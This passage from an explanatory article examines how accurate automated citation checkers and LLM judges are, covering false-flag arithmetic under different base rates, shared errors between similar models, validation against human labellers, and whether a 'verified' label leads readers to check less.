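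The 56% and roughly 90% figures come from different tasks, so the rise doesn't measure how much judges have improved. Checking a claim against one short quotation is easier than finding the relevant sentence on a long page. A judge also needs access to the source. Rao and colleagues cite BibAgent, which was nearly perfect on papers it could open but right on only 66–80% of those behind a paywall.

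### How many flags are right?

Suppose a report has 100 citations, 20 of them bad, and a checker is right 80% of the time on both good and bad ones. It flags 16 of the 20 bad citations and 16 of the 80 good ones, so half of its 32 flags are wrong. Of the 68 citations it passes, 4 are bad.

With the same checker, the share of wrong flags depends on how many citations are bad:

| Bad citations among 100 | Flagged | Flagged wrongly | Passed | Bad among those passed |
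|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 19 | 77 | 1 |
| 20 | 32 | 16 | 68 | 4 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

Flags that are wrong half the time can still save a reader a lot of work. In the example with 20 bad citations, a reader who opens the 32 flagged links finds 16 bad ones, while 32 links chosen at random would contain about 6. Of the citations that pass, 94% are good, compared with 80% of the whole list.

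The same arithmetic is discouraging for journals, because most reference lists contain few or no invented works. About a third of the references in Badalova and Mayr's test had a problem. If RefChecker had the same error rates on a list of 100 references with one bad one, it would flag about 50 genuine references along with the bad one. An editor who got that many false alarms with every submission would probably soon ignore them.

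### Similar models, similar mistakes

A second checker helps most if its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's. In the example with 20 bad citations, two checkers with independent errors would both miss about one (20 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8), while two with identical errors would still miss four. The independent pair would also flag more good citations, about 29 instead of 16, if a flag from either checker is enough.

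The model that writes the answer and the model that checks it can also make the same mistake. If a confusing table in the library's report leads one model to read visits as loans, a similar model may read it the same way and pass the sentence. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) warns of this problem in its own results. GPT-4 judged whether sources supported the answers with about 85% accuracy, but the answers came from Microsoft's New Bing, which also ran on GPT-4. The paper doesn't measure how much this affected the score.

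Using another company's model may not solve the problem. Thakur and colleagues also gave their disputed pairs to Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For pairs that the assessors had labelled from scratch, Llama's agreement with GPT-4o was 0.60, while the second person's agreement with GPT-4o was 0.29. Some of the agreement between the two models may mean that both were right, but the second person's verdicts suggest that the models also shared errors. A title search or a word-for-word comparison avoids this risk because no model has to interpret the text.

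### Who checks the checker?

Researchers usually test a judge by having people label a sample of its cases. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), three annotators each labelled 200 examples for each of five tasks. Agreement between their majority verdicts and the judge, GPT-4o mini, ranged from a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between its judge and an expert who reviewed citations in Chinese legal reports.

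Such results depend on who does the labelling. In an earlier comparison by Hwang and colleagues, the judge and the experts agreed on citation recall in 63% of cases when the questions were close to the experts' fields. Agreement fell to 53% when the experts had written the questions themselves on topics they knew very well. The two groups had only 20 and 25 questions, so the drop could be due to chance. Still, a specialist may well notice gaps in the evidence that both the model and a general reader miss.

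Another safeguard is to check whether a study's conclusions hold without the judge. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* recalculated its results using only the fields that fixed rules had decided, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. This supports the ranking but doesn't show whether any particular entry is right.

A reader of a single report should also check some of the citations that passed, since the flagged ones will get attention anyway. A small sample can miss the bad ones. If 4 of the 68 passed citations are bad, a random sample of ten has only a 48% chance of including at least one of them.

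### Does a "verified" mark make people check less?

Researchers could test whether a "verified" mark changes how often people open the links by showing it on a random selection of answers. None of the user experiments described so far did this. The interviewee who told Warren and colleagues she would trust a very confident chatbot to have double-checked its answer might react to a mark the same way.

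The TREC comparison is the closest evidence. For 14 further topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own, and agreement rose from 56% to 72%. Thakur and colleagues report that the assessors tended to agree with GPT-4o unless it had made an obvious mistake. The topics were different, so the label may not explain the whole rise, and it may also have helped the assessors notice things they would have missed. The assessors found no support in 31% of the pairs, compared with 19% for GPT-4o, so they didn't simply copy its labels. They were trained and had to read every passage, so the study can't show whether a mark would stop an ordinary reader from opening the link.

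The mark can do the most harm to people who would have checked most carefully without it. In the earlier report with 20 bad citations, a reader who opens one link in ten at random would find an average of 0.4 bad ones among the 68 that passed. If the mark ended these checks, the reader would miss very little, and the flags might well make up for it. A lawyer who would otherwise have read all 100 sources would have found every bad citation, but will miss four by trusting the mark.

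The word "verified" can also refer to different checks. It would mean that the page loads if urlhealth did the check, or that the quotation is on the page if the check was a word-for-word search. Readers will probably take it to mean that the claim is true, which none of these programs tests. With a label such as "page loads" or "quotation found", they would at least know what is left to check.
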